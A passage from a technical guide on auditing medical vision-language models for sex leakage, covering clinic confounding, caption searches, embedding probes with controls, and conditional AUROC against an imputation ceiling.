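An odds ratio of 5.4 can arise even if sex and diagnosis are unrelated at every clinic. Suppose the example cohort came from the two clinics described earlier, clinic A with 900 men and 100 women and clinic B with 100 men and 900 women. Clinic A treats mostly severe cases, and 75% of its patients have the disease, whatever their sex. At clinic B, 25% of the men and 25% of the women have it.

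| | Men with the diagnosis | Men without | Women with the diagnosis | Women without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 675 | 225 | 75 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Clinic B | 25 | 75 | 225 | 675 | 1.0 |
| Pooled | 700 | 300 | 300 | 700 | 5.4 |

The pooled row is the example cohort, in which men are ill more often only because most of them came from the clinic with more disease.

To combine several sites without creating this effect, one can use the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio. For site $k$, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the numbers of men with and without the diagnosis, $c_k$ and $d_k$ the same for women, and $n_k$ the total:

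$$OR_{MH}=\frac{\sum_k a_k d_k/n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k/n_k}$$

For the two clinics, the top and bottom are both 33.75, so the ratio is 1.0. This ratio is an average and can hide differences between sites. If 70% of men and 30% of women were ill at one clinic, and the reverse held at another of the same size and sex ratio, both the pooled and the Mantel–Haenszel ratio would be 1. The separate rows are therefore worth checking as well.

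A ratio of 1.0 within each clinic suggests that the pooled difference comes from recruitment, not biology, and that later tests should compare men and women within a clinic. The dataset still isn't safe, because the encoder can learn to recognize the clinic or use sex as a stand-in for it. If the ratio stayed near 5.4 in both clinics, the mix of clinics could not explain the difference, and the auditor would check scanner and age next. Age needs its own table because many diseases become more common with age, and the men and women in a dataset may differ in age.

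Dividing patients this way soon produces very small groups. Clinic A has only 25 healthy women, so the 95% interval around its odds ratio of 1.0 runs from 0.6 to 1.6. If a cell has only five patients, the interval extends from the odds ratio by a factor of at least 2.4 in each direction, however many patients are in the other cells. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) had this problem with a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its test set crosses two sexes, three age bands and seven findings, each present or absent, which makes 84 cells with 72 images in each. The paper excluded pneumonia because the collection had only five positive cases among men over 80, and it merged the two oldest age bands.

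The same study checked how the X-rays were taken. The beam enters from the front in an AP view, which is often used for patients too ill to stand, and from the back in a PA view. The share of AP images differed by 3.1 percentage points between the sexes and by 5.8 points across age bands, so the view was unlikely to explain differences in accuracy between the groups.

Image files can also reveal the diagnosis without any anatomy. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, gave a small classifier only file properties such as image width and height, or the part of the patient number that identifies the sub-collection. In one mammography dataset, image dimensions alone separated suspicious from normal breasts with an AUROC of 1.00 in a local copy and 0.98 in a public archive. In another dataset, CMMD, the sub-collection predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.78.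 *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain-tumour MRI datasets, likewise recommends a baseline that uses only the file header. An auditor can train the same small classifier to predict sex instead of disease. If it succeeds, a later probe that predicts sex from the embedding may be relying on file properties.

Passing such checks is only weak evidence that a dataset is sound. When Toufah and colleagues restricted CMMD to one sub-collection, image dimensions predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.50 and texture with 0.58, both under their limit of 0.60. They then tested the serial number in the patient identifier, which predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.99.

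### Searching the captions

The search for mentions of sex should use the final text that the model trains on, because preparation can add or remove them. *ReXGradient-160K* (2025), a collection of chest X-rays with reports, divides each report into indication, comparison, findings and impression. Sex is most likely to appear in the indication, which gives the patient's background and the reason for the scan, so training only on impressions may exclude it entirely. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite reports and instructs it to delete names and dates but keep sex and age. *FairLLaVA* (2026) instructs its language model to remove all demographic data and past medical history.

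| What to search for | Examples | Pitfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | male, woman, 66M, "Sex: F" | "female" contains "male" |
| Pronouns and titles | he, her, Mrs | "other" contains "her"; a pronoun may refer to a relative or doctor |
| Anatomy and procedures | prostate, uterus, hysterectomy | May come from family history |
| Relatives | husband, wife | "Husband" often indicates that the patient is a woman |
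| Indirect cues | clinic names, devices, stock phrases | No ready-made list exists |

Recording the share of captions that state sex helps show whether the wording or the sex imbalance matters more. In the example cohort, stating sex in about one caption in eight had the same effect as the 70:30 imbalance, so the wording matters more if a search finds sex in half the captions, and the imbalance matters more if it finds sex in 1%. To estimate what the search missed, the auditor can read a random sample of the captions it did not match. If none of 300 states the patient's sex, the true share among unmatched captions is below 1% with 95% confidence.

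Fixed word lists also go out of date. *When algorithms infer gender* reviews keyword searches for transgender and nonbinary patients and finds that the lists tend to reflect how clinicians document and need constant revision. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* that their own list misses "Mx." and newer pronouns. If an editor removes everyone else's pronouns, the patients who use these forms stand out more.

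A better way to find unexpected cues is to compare the words in men's and women's captions. Minot and colleagues ranked words by frequency in each group and scored every word by the difference between its ranks, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Apart from a constant, the score is

$$\left|\frac{1}{r_1^{1/3}}-\frac{1}{r_2^{1/3}}\right|^{3/4}$$

A word that ranks 10th for women and 1,000th for men scores 0.47, while one that ranks 1,000th for women and 100,000th for men scores 0.15. The more common word scores higher even though the ratio of the ranks is the same. In MIMIC-III, pronouns scored highest, followed by words such as "husband", "daughter", "hysterectomy" and "scrotal". The list also included "parathyroid", a word few people would think to search for, since both sexes have that gland. The same method can compare clinics to find the stock phrases that identify them.

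### Why deleting words is not enough

After a search finds words that reveal sex, deleting them can still leave other clues in the text. Minot and colleagues deleted 20 hand-picked words from a set of about 1,300 clinical documents, then trained a language model called BERT to predict the patient's sex from what remained. They measured its success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. The coefficient was 0.94 with the words in place. With the words deleted, it was −0.06 when BERT went through the training data once, but 0.88 when it went through ten times.

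Duong and colleagues obtained a less dramatic result with 1,249 patient descriptions from medical exam questions. When they masked words that indicate sex, a language model's AUROC for guessing the patient's sex fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Such editing can leave other clues, such as a history of breast cancer treatment. The editing instructions in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, call for neutralizing pronouns, nouns and entries like "28F" but keeping all other medical content exactly as written. Deleting that content too would remove some of the information an image-text model is supposed to learn from.

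Many cues are weaker than a cancer history. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) suggests that software can infer race from the other illnesses, medication, social history and patterns of care in clinical summaries, even when the text rarely mentions race. People may miss these cues. In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), models could infer race from nursing notes that didn't explicitly mention it, but 42 physicians struggled to do the same and often admitted they were guessing. Reading a few edited captions and finding no cues is therefore weak evidence that the captions contain none.

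Even perfectly neutral captions would not remove information about sex from the scans. RAD-DINO and DINOv2 were both trained without text, and both encode sex. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, a linear probe predicted sex from DINOv2's embeddings of chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.98. Anatomy also reveals sex in brain scans.

### How far demographic words move a text embedding

Whether a mention of sex matters may depend on what else the caption contains. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, measured this for 36,562 impressions from chest X-ray reports. They ran each impression through the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, first as written and then with each of 24 short phrases in front. The phrases covered every combination of three age groups, four races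 and two sexes. For each impression, they averaged how far the phrases changed the direction of its embedding, measured by cosine similarity.

The average change was 2.8 times as large in the quarter of impressions with the fewest words (1 to 11) as in the quarter with the most (29 to 59). Over the whole range, the change was roughly proportional to the number of words raised to the power −0.67, so doubling an impression's length reduced the change by about 37%.

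The likely reason is that one embedding represents the whole text, and three or four demographic words make up a much larger share of a five-word impression than of a fifty-word one. The encoder accepts 77 tokens (words or parts of words), and adding demographics pushed only 5 of the 62,094 prompts used to train the generators over that limit, so the limit does not explain the difference.

This measurement used the frozen text encoder of an image generator, so the image embeddings of a diagnostic model may not change in the same proportion. The phrases also combined age, race and sex, so the effect of sex cannot be isolated. The result is still a reason to be wary of short templates such as NeuroLIP's.

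Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the impressions without the added phrases. A linear probe on their text embeddings could barely predict sex, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for men and for women) of 0.55, where guessing gives 0.50. Duong and colleagues found a much stronger signal in masked exam questions, which is plausible because an exam question describes a patient's whole case and an impression summarizes one scan. But a large language model can also detect more than a linear probe on CLIP embeddings, so 0.55 may understate how much the impressions reveal about sex.

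### When the caption contains the diagnosis

An Alzheimer's study suggests that caption content can also shape the image encoder, though in that study the diagnosis leaked, not sex. *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (Nicolae and Mocanu, 2026) used 1,075 MRI scans from 982 people who were cognitively normal, had mild cognitive impairment (an early stage of decline) or had Alzheimer's disease. It paired each scan with four numbers instead of a written caption.

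In one version, the numbers were scores from cognitive tests. Doctors had used some of these tests to assign the diagnoses, so the scores nearly revealed the diagnosis. In the other version, the numbers were the volumes of the whole brain and three regions, including the hippocampus. These volumes decrease in Alzheimer's disease, but doctors had not used them to define the diagnosis. Both versions used the same network, training schedule and test patients.

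Each model could diagnose from the scan alone or from the scan and the numbers. The table gives accuracies with 95% confidence intervals. All diagnoses were equally common in the test sets, so guessing would give 50% in the middle column and 33% in the last.

| Paired with the scan | Scan alone: impaired or normal (42 scans) | Scan and numbers: all three diagnoses (63 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scores | 52.4% (37.7–66.6) | 87.3% (76.9–93.4) |
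| Brain volumes | 73.8% (58.9–84.7) | 73.0% (61.0–82.4) |

The model with cognitive scores looked better when it had the scores. Without them, it did no better than chance at telling mild impairment from normal cognition. Nicolae and Mocanu think it could get the diagnosis from the scores, so training did little to make it learn what the disease looks like in a scan. Matching brain volumes, by contrast, requires an encoder to measure anatomy.

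The evidence is weak. The 21-point gap amounts to nine scans, each model was trained only once, and the intervals overlap. An approximate test gave p ≈ 0.04, and Nicolae and Mocanu call the effect suggestive. They also combined the contrastive loss with training on diagnostic labels, so the result may not apply to purely contrastive models.

They did not test whether either version encoded sex. Neither set of numbers includes sex, but men have larger brains on average, so whole-brain volume carries information about it unless someone corrects for head size. The caption that works better for learning anatomy might therefore also leak more information about sex. An auditor listing what the captions contain should mark both the fields that helped to define the diagnosis and those that correlate with sex.

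### What to write down before testing

The auditor should record what the tables and searches show, and what that implies, before seeing any results from the model. Otherwise the auditor can too easily find a medical reason for whatever the model does.

The record starts with what the sex column means. *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* distinguishes sex assigned at birth, legal sex, biological characteristics and gender identity, and a hospital database may contain any of them under the same heading. Then come the groups to compare, including what happens to patients with missing values, and the associations to expect, each with its reason. For the example cohort, if it came from the two clinics, the record might read:

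| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Sex as patients reported it at registration; two values, none missing |
| Groups | Men and women within each clinic; no further split by age, because clinic A has only 25 healthy women |
| Captions | Diagnosis only; no mention of sex or clinic |
| Expected association | Odds ratio of 5.4 overall and 1.0 within each clinic |
| Reason | Recruitment; no known medical reason for more disease in men |
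| Consequence | Run all tests within each clinic; treat a diagnosis that changes with sex as a fault |

The last row would change if the disease were known to be more common in men everywhere, because some use of sex could then be legitimate. Toufah and colleagues therefore never stop a study when age or another demographic variable predicts the diagnosis. They report the association as context, since it may reflect the patient population rather than a defect in the data.

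Their study also shows how precise the record has to be. They had fixed their limit of 0.60 in writing, but had not specified whether it applied to a single division of the patients into training and test sets or to the average over 20. That choice determined whether CBIS-DDSM, a collection of digitized mammograms, exceeded the limit. Image dimensions predicted cancer with an average AUROC of 0.654 over the 20 random divisions, but the AUROC was below 0.60 on the official divisions for masses and for calcifications. They disclosed that they chose the average after seeing the results.

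## Measuring whether sex can be read from the embedding

The standard way to test whether embeddings encode sex is to train a probe to predict it from frozen embeddings, then score the probe on patients not used in training. Asking people to guess sex from the scans is not a substitute. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear probe on a frozen chest X-ray model predicted demographics better than three radiologists did.

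### From scans to an AUROC

The auditor first runs every scan through the image encoder and saves the embeddings. The encoder's weights must stay fixed, because training them to predict sex could create the signal that the auditor is testing for. The embeddings should come from the layer that the diagnosis uses. For BiomedCLIP, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* used the 512 numbers of the image embedding. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 768 numbers from just before the final projection, whereas zero-shot diagnosis uses the numbers after it.

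Next, the auditor divides the patients into training, validation and test groups, keeping all scans of one patient in the same group. Otherwise, a probe could predict sex by matching a test scan to a training scan of the same patient, since a patient's recorded sex is normally the same for every scan. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) shows this risk in brain scans. The study embedded repeat scans of 150 people with an encoder called AnatCL, and for 92% of the scans, the most similar other embedding came from the same person. A probe that copied the sex of the most similar scan would therefore be right about 96% of the time, 92% by matching the person and half of the remaining 8% by chance. With each person's scans kept together, the study's own probe reached a balanced accuracy of only 68%.

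The auditor then trains the probe on the training group, chooses its settings using the validation group, and computes the AUROC on the test group. If patients have several scans, the auditor can average each patient's embeddings, as *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* did, or keep the scans separate and account for repeated patients when computing the confidence interval.

To get a 95% interval for the AUROC, the auditor randomly draws as many patients as the test group contains, with replacement, and includes all scans of each drawn patient. The auditor repeats this 1,000 times, computes the AUROC each time, and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) resampled patients this way in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* because several images of one patient are not independent. If every patient had ten nearly identical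 scans, resampling single images would make the interval about three times too narrow.

A formula gives a quick idea of the noise. For a probe that has learned nothing, tested on $m$ men and $f$ women with one embedding each, the standard error of the AUROC is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+f+1}{12\,m\,f}}$$

In a test on 100 men and 100 women, 95% of probes that cannot distinguish sex will have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58. With 1,000 of each, the range narrows to 0.475 to 0.525. An AUROC of 0.56 is therefore clear evidence of a sex signal in the larger test, but could easily be due to chance in the smaller one.

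Resampling test patients doesn't show how much the result would change if the probe were trained on different patients, so it helps to repeat the whole procedure with several splits. He et al. used five splits, calculated the AUROC for each, and averaged the five values. Pooling the scores first would have combined scores from different probes, which may be on different scales.

### What each probe can detect

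A linear probe looks for a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers that is higher for one sex. The usual diagnostic methods also use weighted sums, so any sex information the probe finds could directly affect a diagnosis. The probe misses information that appears only in nonlinear combinations of the numbers. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the signs match in men and differ in women. Any weighted sum then has an AUROC of 0.5, although multiplying the two numbers gives the sex of every patient.

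A nearest-neighbour probe finds the training patients with the most similar embeddings and counts how many are men. It would solve the matching-signs puzzle, but it can miss a signal that a linear probe detects perfectly, because it weights every number in the embedding equally. Suppose one of 512 numbers is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the other 511 vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. A difference in sex adds 4 to the squared distance between two patients. The other numbers add about 1,022 on average, with a standard deviation of about 64, so a patient's nearest neighbours are hardly more likely than chance to be of the same sex.

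The small neural probe, a multilayer perceptron with one or two hidden layers, can learn which numbers matter and how they combine. In return it needs more patients and more care in training. Its advantage is clearest after someone has tried to remove sex. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* applied an erasure method that targets what linear probes can read, and tested both kinds of probe before and after:

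| AUROC for sex | Linear, before | Linear, after | Neural, before | Neural, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

The choice of probe hardly mattered before erasure, but afterwards the neural probe could still predict sex from RAD-DINO embeddings almost perfectly. A poor score shows only that a particular probe, as trained, failed to detect sex, so an auditor should try all three probes and report every score.

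### Shuffled labels and an untrained encoder

A probe can do well because of what it has memorized. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a study of language models, introduced a control for this, in which the probe has to learn a random label for each word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the resulting measure, selectivity, as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

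The idea needs adapting for patients. A word can occur in both the training and the test data with the same random label, so a probe can score well by memorizing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for such a task is a pure memorizer. When the data are split by patient, no test patient appears in training, so memorizing doesn't help. Any probe trained on shuffled sexes should score about 0.5 on average, so the control becomes a check on the procedure.

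In a permutation test, the auditor reassigns the sexes at random among patients, giving all scans of one patient the same sex, then retrains and retests the probe, perhaps 100 times. The spread of the test scores shows how high a probe can score by luck. If their average is well above 0.5, something is wrong, most likely that some patients are in both the training and test sets. Training scores can't be used for this because, with 512 numbers per patient, a linear probe can almost always fit any assignment of sexes to 513 training patients without error.

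The second control replaces the trained encoder with an untrained one of the same design, with random weights. Its output still depends on the pixels, so a probe may be able to read sex from it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probes identified parts of speech about as well from a random representation as from one layer of a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that even accuracy on random labels fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, which is a reason to run both controls.

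If a probe for sex scores 0.80 on the untrained encoder and 0.95 on the trained one, training has made sex easier to read. The 0.80 also reflects leakage and should not be subtracted as a baseline, because anyone who received the untrained embeddings could infer sex from them.

Neither control isolates the effect of the captions. That would require training the same encoder on the same scans with different text. To compare diagnostic errors, Lotfinia and colleagues trained some encoders on reports without demographic terms and others on reports with an added sentence giving race, sex and age band. Probing such a pair of encoders for sex would directly measure how much the wording contributes.

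### Six chest X-ray models

Sourget and colleagues applied all three probes to six CLIP-type models. They used 8,950 chest X-rays from the official test portion of MIMIC-CXR to avoid scans the models had trained on. They then divided these X-rays by patient into new training, validation and test groups.

They also looked for the sensitive attributes in plots. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. A plot of the first two components reduces each embedding from hundreds of numbers to two. In most of the models, images and texts formed two clearly separate clusters, but patients of different sex, race and age were mixed together. The embeddings can still contain information about sex that such a plot doesn't show. The table gives the AUROCs of the probes for sex and, in the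 last column, each model's average zero-shot AUROC for six chest conditions.

| Model | Linear | Nearest neighbours | Neural | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| BioViL | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

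The plots failed because they show only the two directions with the most variation, out of hundreds, and sex need not be one of them. But when *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) plotted the embeddings of a network trained to predict sex and race as well as disease, the first component clearly separated men from women. A PCA plot can therefore reveal a sex signal but cannot rule one out. Sourget and colleagues also subtracted the average embedding of women from that of men and found small differences spread over many dimensions, whereas a few dimensions accounted for most of the gap between images and texts.

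A model's ranking can depend heavily on the choice of probe. MedCLIP encodes sex least of the six models by the linear probe, but ranks third by the neural probe. Its sex signal may not really be nonlinear, however, because the linear probes in this study may have performed worse than a weighted sum can. Zero-shot prediction is itself a weighted sum, and Tiu and colleagues used it to predict sex from a version of CheXzero with an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.75 for the linear probe here. For BioViL-T, Pérez-García and colleagues reached 75.1% accuracy with a linear classifier and far more scans, which is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.65 here. This is only a suspicion, because the model versions and patients differ, but an auditor who gets a low linear score should check that the probe has finished training before interpreting the result.

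CXR-CLIP shows that a model can encode sex very well without being able to diagnose. Sex can be read almost perfectly from its embeddings, yet its zero-shot diagnoses are barely better than guessing.

How strongly an attribute was encoded also did not predict where the models performed unequally. The neural probe predicted sex better than age in all six models, but the diagnostic gaps were larger for age. Results for Asian patients and for those aged 18 to 25 were often unusually good or bad, which may be noise because both groups had few patients with each disease.

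Sourget and colleagues also tested whether the models use chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a drain, which shows on the X-ray. Using the 25,596 test images of another collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, they compared performance when all pneumothorax patients had drains with performance when none did. Their score combines precision and sensitivity and runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. Five of the six models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher with drains. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which could not detect pneumothorax even with drains present.

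The drain result suggests that the models respond partly to the treatment, although the two sets of patients may also differ in other ways. It helps test whether the models depend on the suspected shortcut, because it compares diagnoses with and without it. The sex probes involve no diagnosis, and Sourget and colleagues warn that the probe results do not show that a model uses sex as a shortcut.

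### Brain scans without any text

The brain-MRI study by Bajar and colleagues is useful here because it used no text. They tested five frozen encoders on two collections of repeat scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease, OASIS-2 (150 people) and MIRIAD (69 people). Their probe was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and can pick up nonlinear patterns. No person's scans appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.50.

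| Encoder | Training | OASIS-2 | MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Contrastive, guided by anatomical measurements and age | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Contrastive, two altered views of each scan | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Contrastive, two altered views of each scan | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| DINO-ViT | One network imitates another, on everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| SAM-Med3D | Outlining organs, with human labels | 0.86 | 0.89 |

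Sex could be read from the embeddings of all five encoders, so an encoder can learn it without captions. The three contrastive encoders had the highest score and the two lowest, so contrastive training is a poor predictor of how strongly an encoder will reveal sex.

How the scans were prepared may explain more. AnatCL and 3D-Neuro-SimCLR, which revealed sex least, use scans that software has aligned to a common brain template. This alignment can reduce differences in overall brain size, one of the most obvious sex differences in the brain. SAM-Med3D had no brain-specific preparation and scored much higher. Bajar and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the encoders differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle it.

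Precision is also limited because MIRIAD's 523 scans come from only 69 people. If each person counts once, the 95% margin is about 5 percentage points around the highest score and 11 around the lowest. The encoders also rank differently on revealing sex than on recognizing people. AnatCL was the best at matching two scans of the same person, but sex was hardest to predict from its embeddings, so a test for one kind of privacy risk can't replace a test for another.

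### When thirteen detectors disagree

Other tools besides probes can find an attribute in embeddings. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 20 methods in one software package and compared 13 that need only embeddings and labels. The package counts how many methods flag an attribute. The comparison used seven encoders with 2,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert and four encoders with about 1,500 from MIMIC-CXR. MedSigLIP was the only image-text model among the encoders.

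Most of the detectors were also tested on artificial embeddings in which the two groups did not differ. A sound detector should find no difference in these embeddings.

| Detector | Flags when groups do not differ | Encoders flagged for sex, CheXpert (of 7) | MIMIC-CXR (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (HBAC) | Never | 7 | 4 |
| Probe | Never | 6 | 3 |
| Statistical test of each number | In 40% of runs | 0 | 0 |
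| Distance between group averages | Never with 128 numbers, always with 256 or more | 0 | 0 |
| Frequency analysis | Always with 512 numbers | 7 | 3 |
| Bias direction (PCA) | Always | 7 | 4 |
| Sufficient input subsets (SIS) | Always | 7 | 4 |
| Demographic parity | Always | 7 | 3 |
| Equalized odds | Never | 5 | 1 |
| Intersectional analysis | Not tested | 7 | 1 |
| Three methods that track training losses | Never | 0 | 0 |

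The bias-direction method, SIS and demographic parity flagged every artificial dataset, whether or not the groups differed, so a flag from any of them is no evidence of a difference. Cajas and colleagues advise leaving all three out when interpreting the counts. For sex, this reduces the number of flags per encoder from between 6 and 8 out of 13 to between 3 and 5 out of 10 on CheXpert, and from 5 or 6 to between 2 and 4 on MIMIC-CXR. (The paper gives 2 to 3 for MIMIC-CXR, but its row for MedSigLIP contains four.) Frequency analysis is also suspect for RAD-DINO, because its embeddings have 768 dimensions and the method already fails at 512.

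Cajas and colleagues think the disagreements show how the embeddings store an attribute. In their view, sex lies along a simple direction that a probe can find, while race is more scattered and needs other methods. This may be partly right. For instance, a thinly spread sex signal would explain why the statistical test failed. If 768 independent numbers each differed between the sexes by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the best weighted sum of them would have an AUROC of 0.975. A test of one number at a time, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women and a correction for making 768 tests, would pick out only about 30 of them. The artificial data put the whole difference into a few numbers, which suits such tests much better.

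But thresholds can also produce disagreement. Within every encoder, age and race triggered the same detectors, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to the conversion of scores into flags, not to similarity between the attributes. The calibration on artificial data doesn't carry over well either. The distance method always raised false alarms on artificial embeddings with 256 or more dimensions, yet it flagged nothing in the chest X-ray embeddings, including RAD-DINO's 768-dimensional ones.

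Counting flags can even hide a strong signal. Requiring seven flags eliminated all false alarms on artificial data, but no encoder reached seven for sex on MIMIC-CXR. That includes RAD-DINO, even though a probe predicted sex from its embeddings almost without error (an F1 score of 0.990, where 1 is perfect). An auditor can learn more from one well-tested probe, reported as an AUROC with an interval, than from a count of flags.

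### What the diagnosis already implies

As the example cohort showed, an embedding that contains only the diagnosis can still reveal sex to some extent, which He and colleagues call imputation. Conditional leakage is the information about sex that the embedding gives beyond what the diagnosis implies.

The limit of imputation is easy to calculate. In the example cohort, 70% of the men and 30% of the women have the disease. Suppose someone knows only the diagnosis and guesses that sick patients are men. For a randomly chosen man and woman, there are three possible outcomes:

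- The man is sick and the woman healthy, with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The guess ranks them correctly.
- Both are sick or both are healthy, with a probability of 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42. This is a tie and counts half.
- The man is healthy and the woman sick, with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The guess is wrong.

The AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. In general, if β is the share of men with the diagnosis minus the share of women, the highest AUROC that the diagnosis alone can give is

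$$0.5+\frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling. Here β is 0.4. The ceiling is an estimate, and with 1,000 men and 1,000 women its 95% interval is about 0.68 to 0.72.

They also prove that an embedding without conditional leakage can't beat the ceiling. If sick men have the same distribution of probe scores as sick women, and healthy men the same as healthy women, then pairs with the same diagnosis are coin tosses. With $A$ for the chance that a sick patient gets a higher score than a healthy one, the AUROC for sex works out as

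$$0.5+\beta\,(A-0.5)$$

Since $A$ lies between 0 and 1, the result can't exceed the ceiling, so a probe score clearly above it shows conditional leakage. For a single diagnosis to explain even the lowest neural score in the study by Sourget and colleagues, 0.86, the shares of men and women who have it would have to differ by at least 72 percentage points. The formula covers only one yes-or-no diagnosis. If patients have several, an auditor can train a small classifier to predict sex from all the diagnostic labels and use its AUROC as the threshold.

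### Why a score below the ceiling proves nothing

A probe score above the 0.70 ceiling shows that the embedding holds information about sex beyond what the diagnosis reveals, but a score below it does not rule this out. Suppose an embedding holds a faint sex signal and no information about the disease. A probe could then reach an AUROC of 0.65, below the ceiling, even though none of that score comes from the diagnosis.

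As a more extreme example, suppose the embedding is a single number that equals 4 for healthy men, 3 for healthy women, 2 for sick men and 1 for sick women. Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can then read the patient's sex from the number. Over the whole cohort, however, the number's AUROC for sex is 0.51, because it is higher for the man in the 42% of man-woman pairs with the same diagnosis and the 9% with a healthy man and a sick woman, but lower for him in the 49% with a sick man and a healthy woman.

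| What the embedding contains | All patients | Sick patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis only | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A faint sex signal only | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The number from 1 to 4 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first column makes the harmless embedding look the worst and the most revealing one look the safest. The other two columns rank the embeddings correctly, which is why the auditor must test for sex among patients with the same diagnosis.

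Conditional AUROC combines those two columns. It is the chance that a randomly chosen man scores above a randomly chosen woman with the same diagnosis. It equals the average of the AUROCs within each diagnosis, weighted by the number of man-woman pairs in each. In the example cohort, both weights are 700 × 300 = 210,000, so the result is a plain average.

The conditional AUROC weights each diagnosis by its number of male-female pairs, so it can hide sex leakage in a less common diagnosis. If 100 men and 100 women are sick and 900 of each are healthy, 99% of the pairs are healthy. An AUROC of 0.90 among the sick and 0.50 among the healthy then gives a conditional AUROC of 0.505. He and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the AUROC for each diagnosis.

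They showed the problem on real scans, with chest tubes in place of sex. In 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 88% of the images with a tube also showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. That makes β 0.77 and the ceiling 0.886. From untouched RAD-DINO embeddings, their probes detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.934, above the ceiling. They then applied a standard linear erasure method and repeated the test. The score fell to 0.804, which would pass a comparison with the ceiling, but the conditional AUROC was still 0.771, with an interval from 0.744 to 0.797. (They go on to prove that, when attribute and diagnosis are associated, no erasure can remove both the overall and the within-diagnosis linear signal and keep a linear signal for the diagnosis.)

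### Testing within each diagnosis

The auditor can train a separate probe for each diagnosis or, like He and colleagues, train one probe that receives the diagnosis as an extra input. A single linear probe must use the same weights for sick and healthy patients, but a neural probe can treat them differently and so could decode the number from 1 to 4.

For the shuffled control, sex also has to be shuffled within each diagnosis, because shuffling it across the whole cohort would destroy its link with the diagnosis too. Shuffling within each diagnosis keeps 700 men among the sick and 300 among the healthy, so the control differs from the real data only in what the embedding adds. He and colleagues shuffled tube labels this way 20 times and took the 97.5th percentile of the scores as their limit. The limit was 0.578, well above 0.5, partly because each test group had only 34 images with a tube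 but no pneumothorax, and these determined about half of the conditional AUROC.

A sex signal can also go undetected when groups are small. Among 259 CheXpert images with no finding, only one of the 13 detectors in ShortKit-ML flagged sex, and it was one of the three that always do. Among 545 such images from MIMIC-CXR, three of the more useful detectors flagged it. The CheXpert result probably doesn't mean that sex can't be predicted from scans with no finding, because Pérez-García and colleagues predicted it almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's embeddings of such scans.

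A high conditional AUROC still does not prove that the encoder has learned anatomy. Suppose the example cohort came from the two clinics described earlier, and the embedding encodes only diagnosis and clinic. Among sick patients, 96% of the men but only 25% of the women come from clinic A. Guessing that clinic A's patients are men gives an AUROC of 0.86, and the AUROC is the same for healthy patients. To rule this out, the auditor has to compare men and women with the same diagnosis and clinic. For healthy patients at clinic A, that leaves 225 men and 25 women, so a probe with no information about sex could score between 0.38 and 0.62 by chance.

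## Testing whether the diagnosis depends on sex

To find out whether the diagnosis would change without the sex signal, an auditor has to examine the diagnostic scores or rerun the diagnosis after changing the embedding, the training data or the scan.

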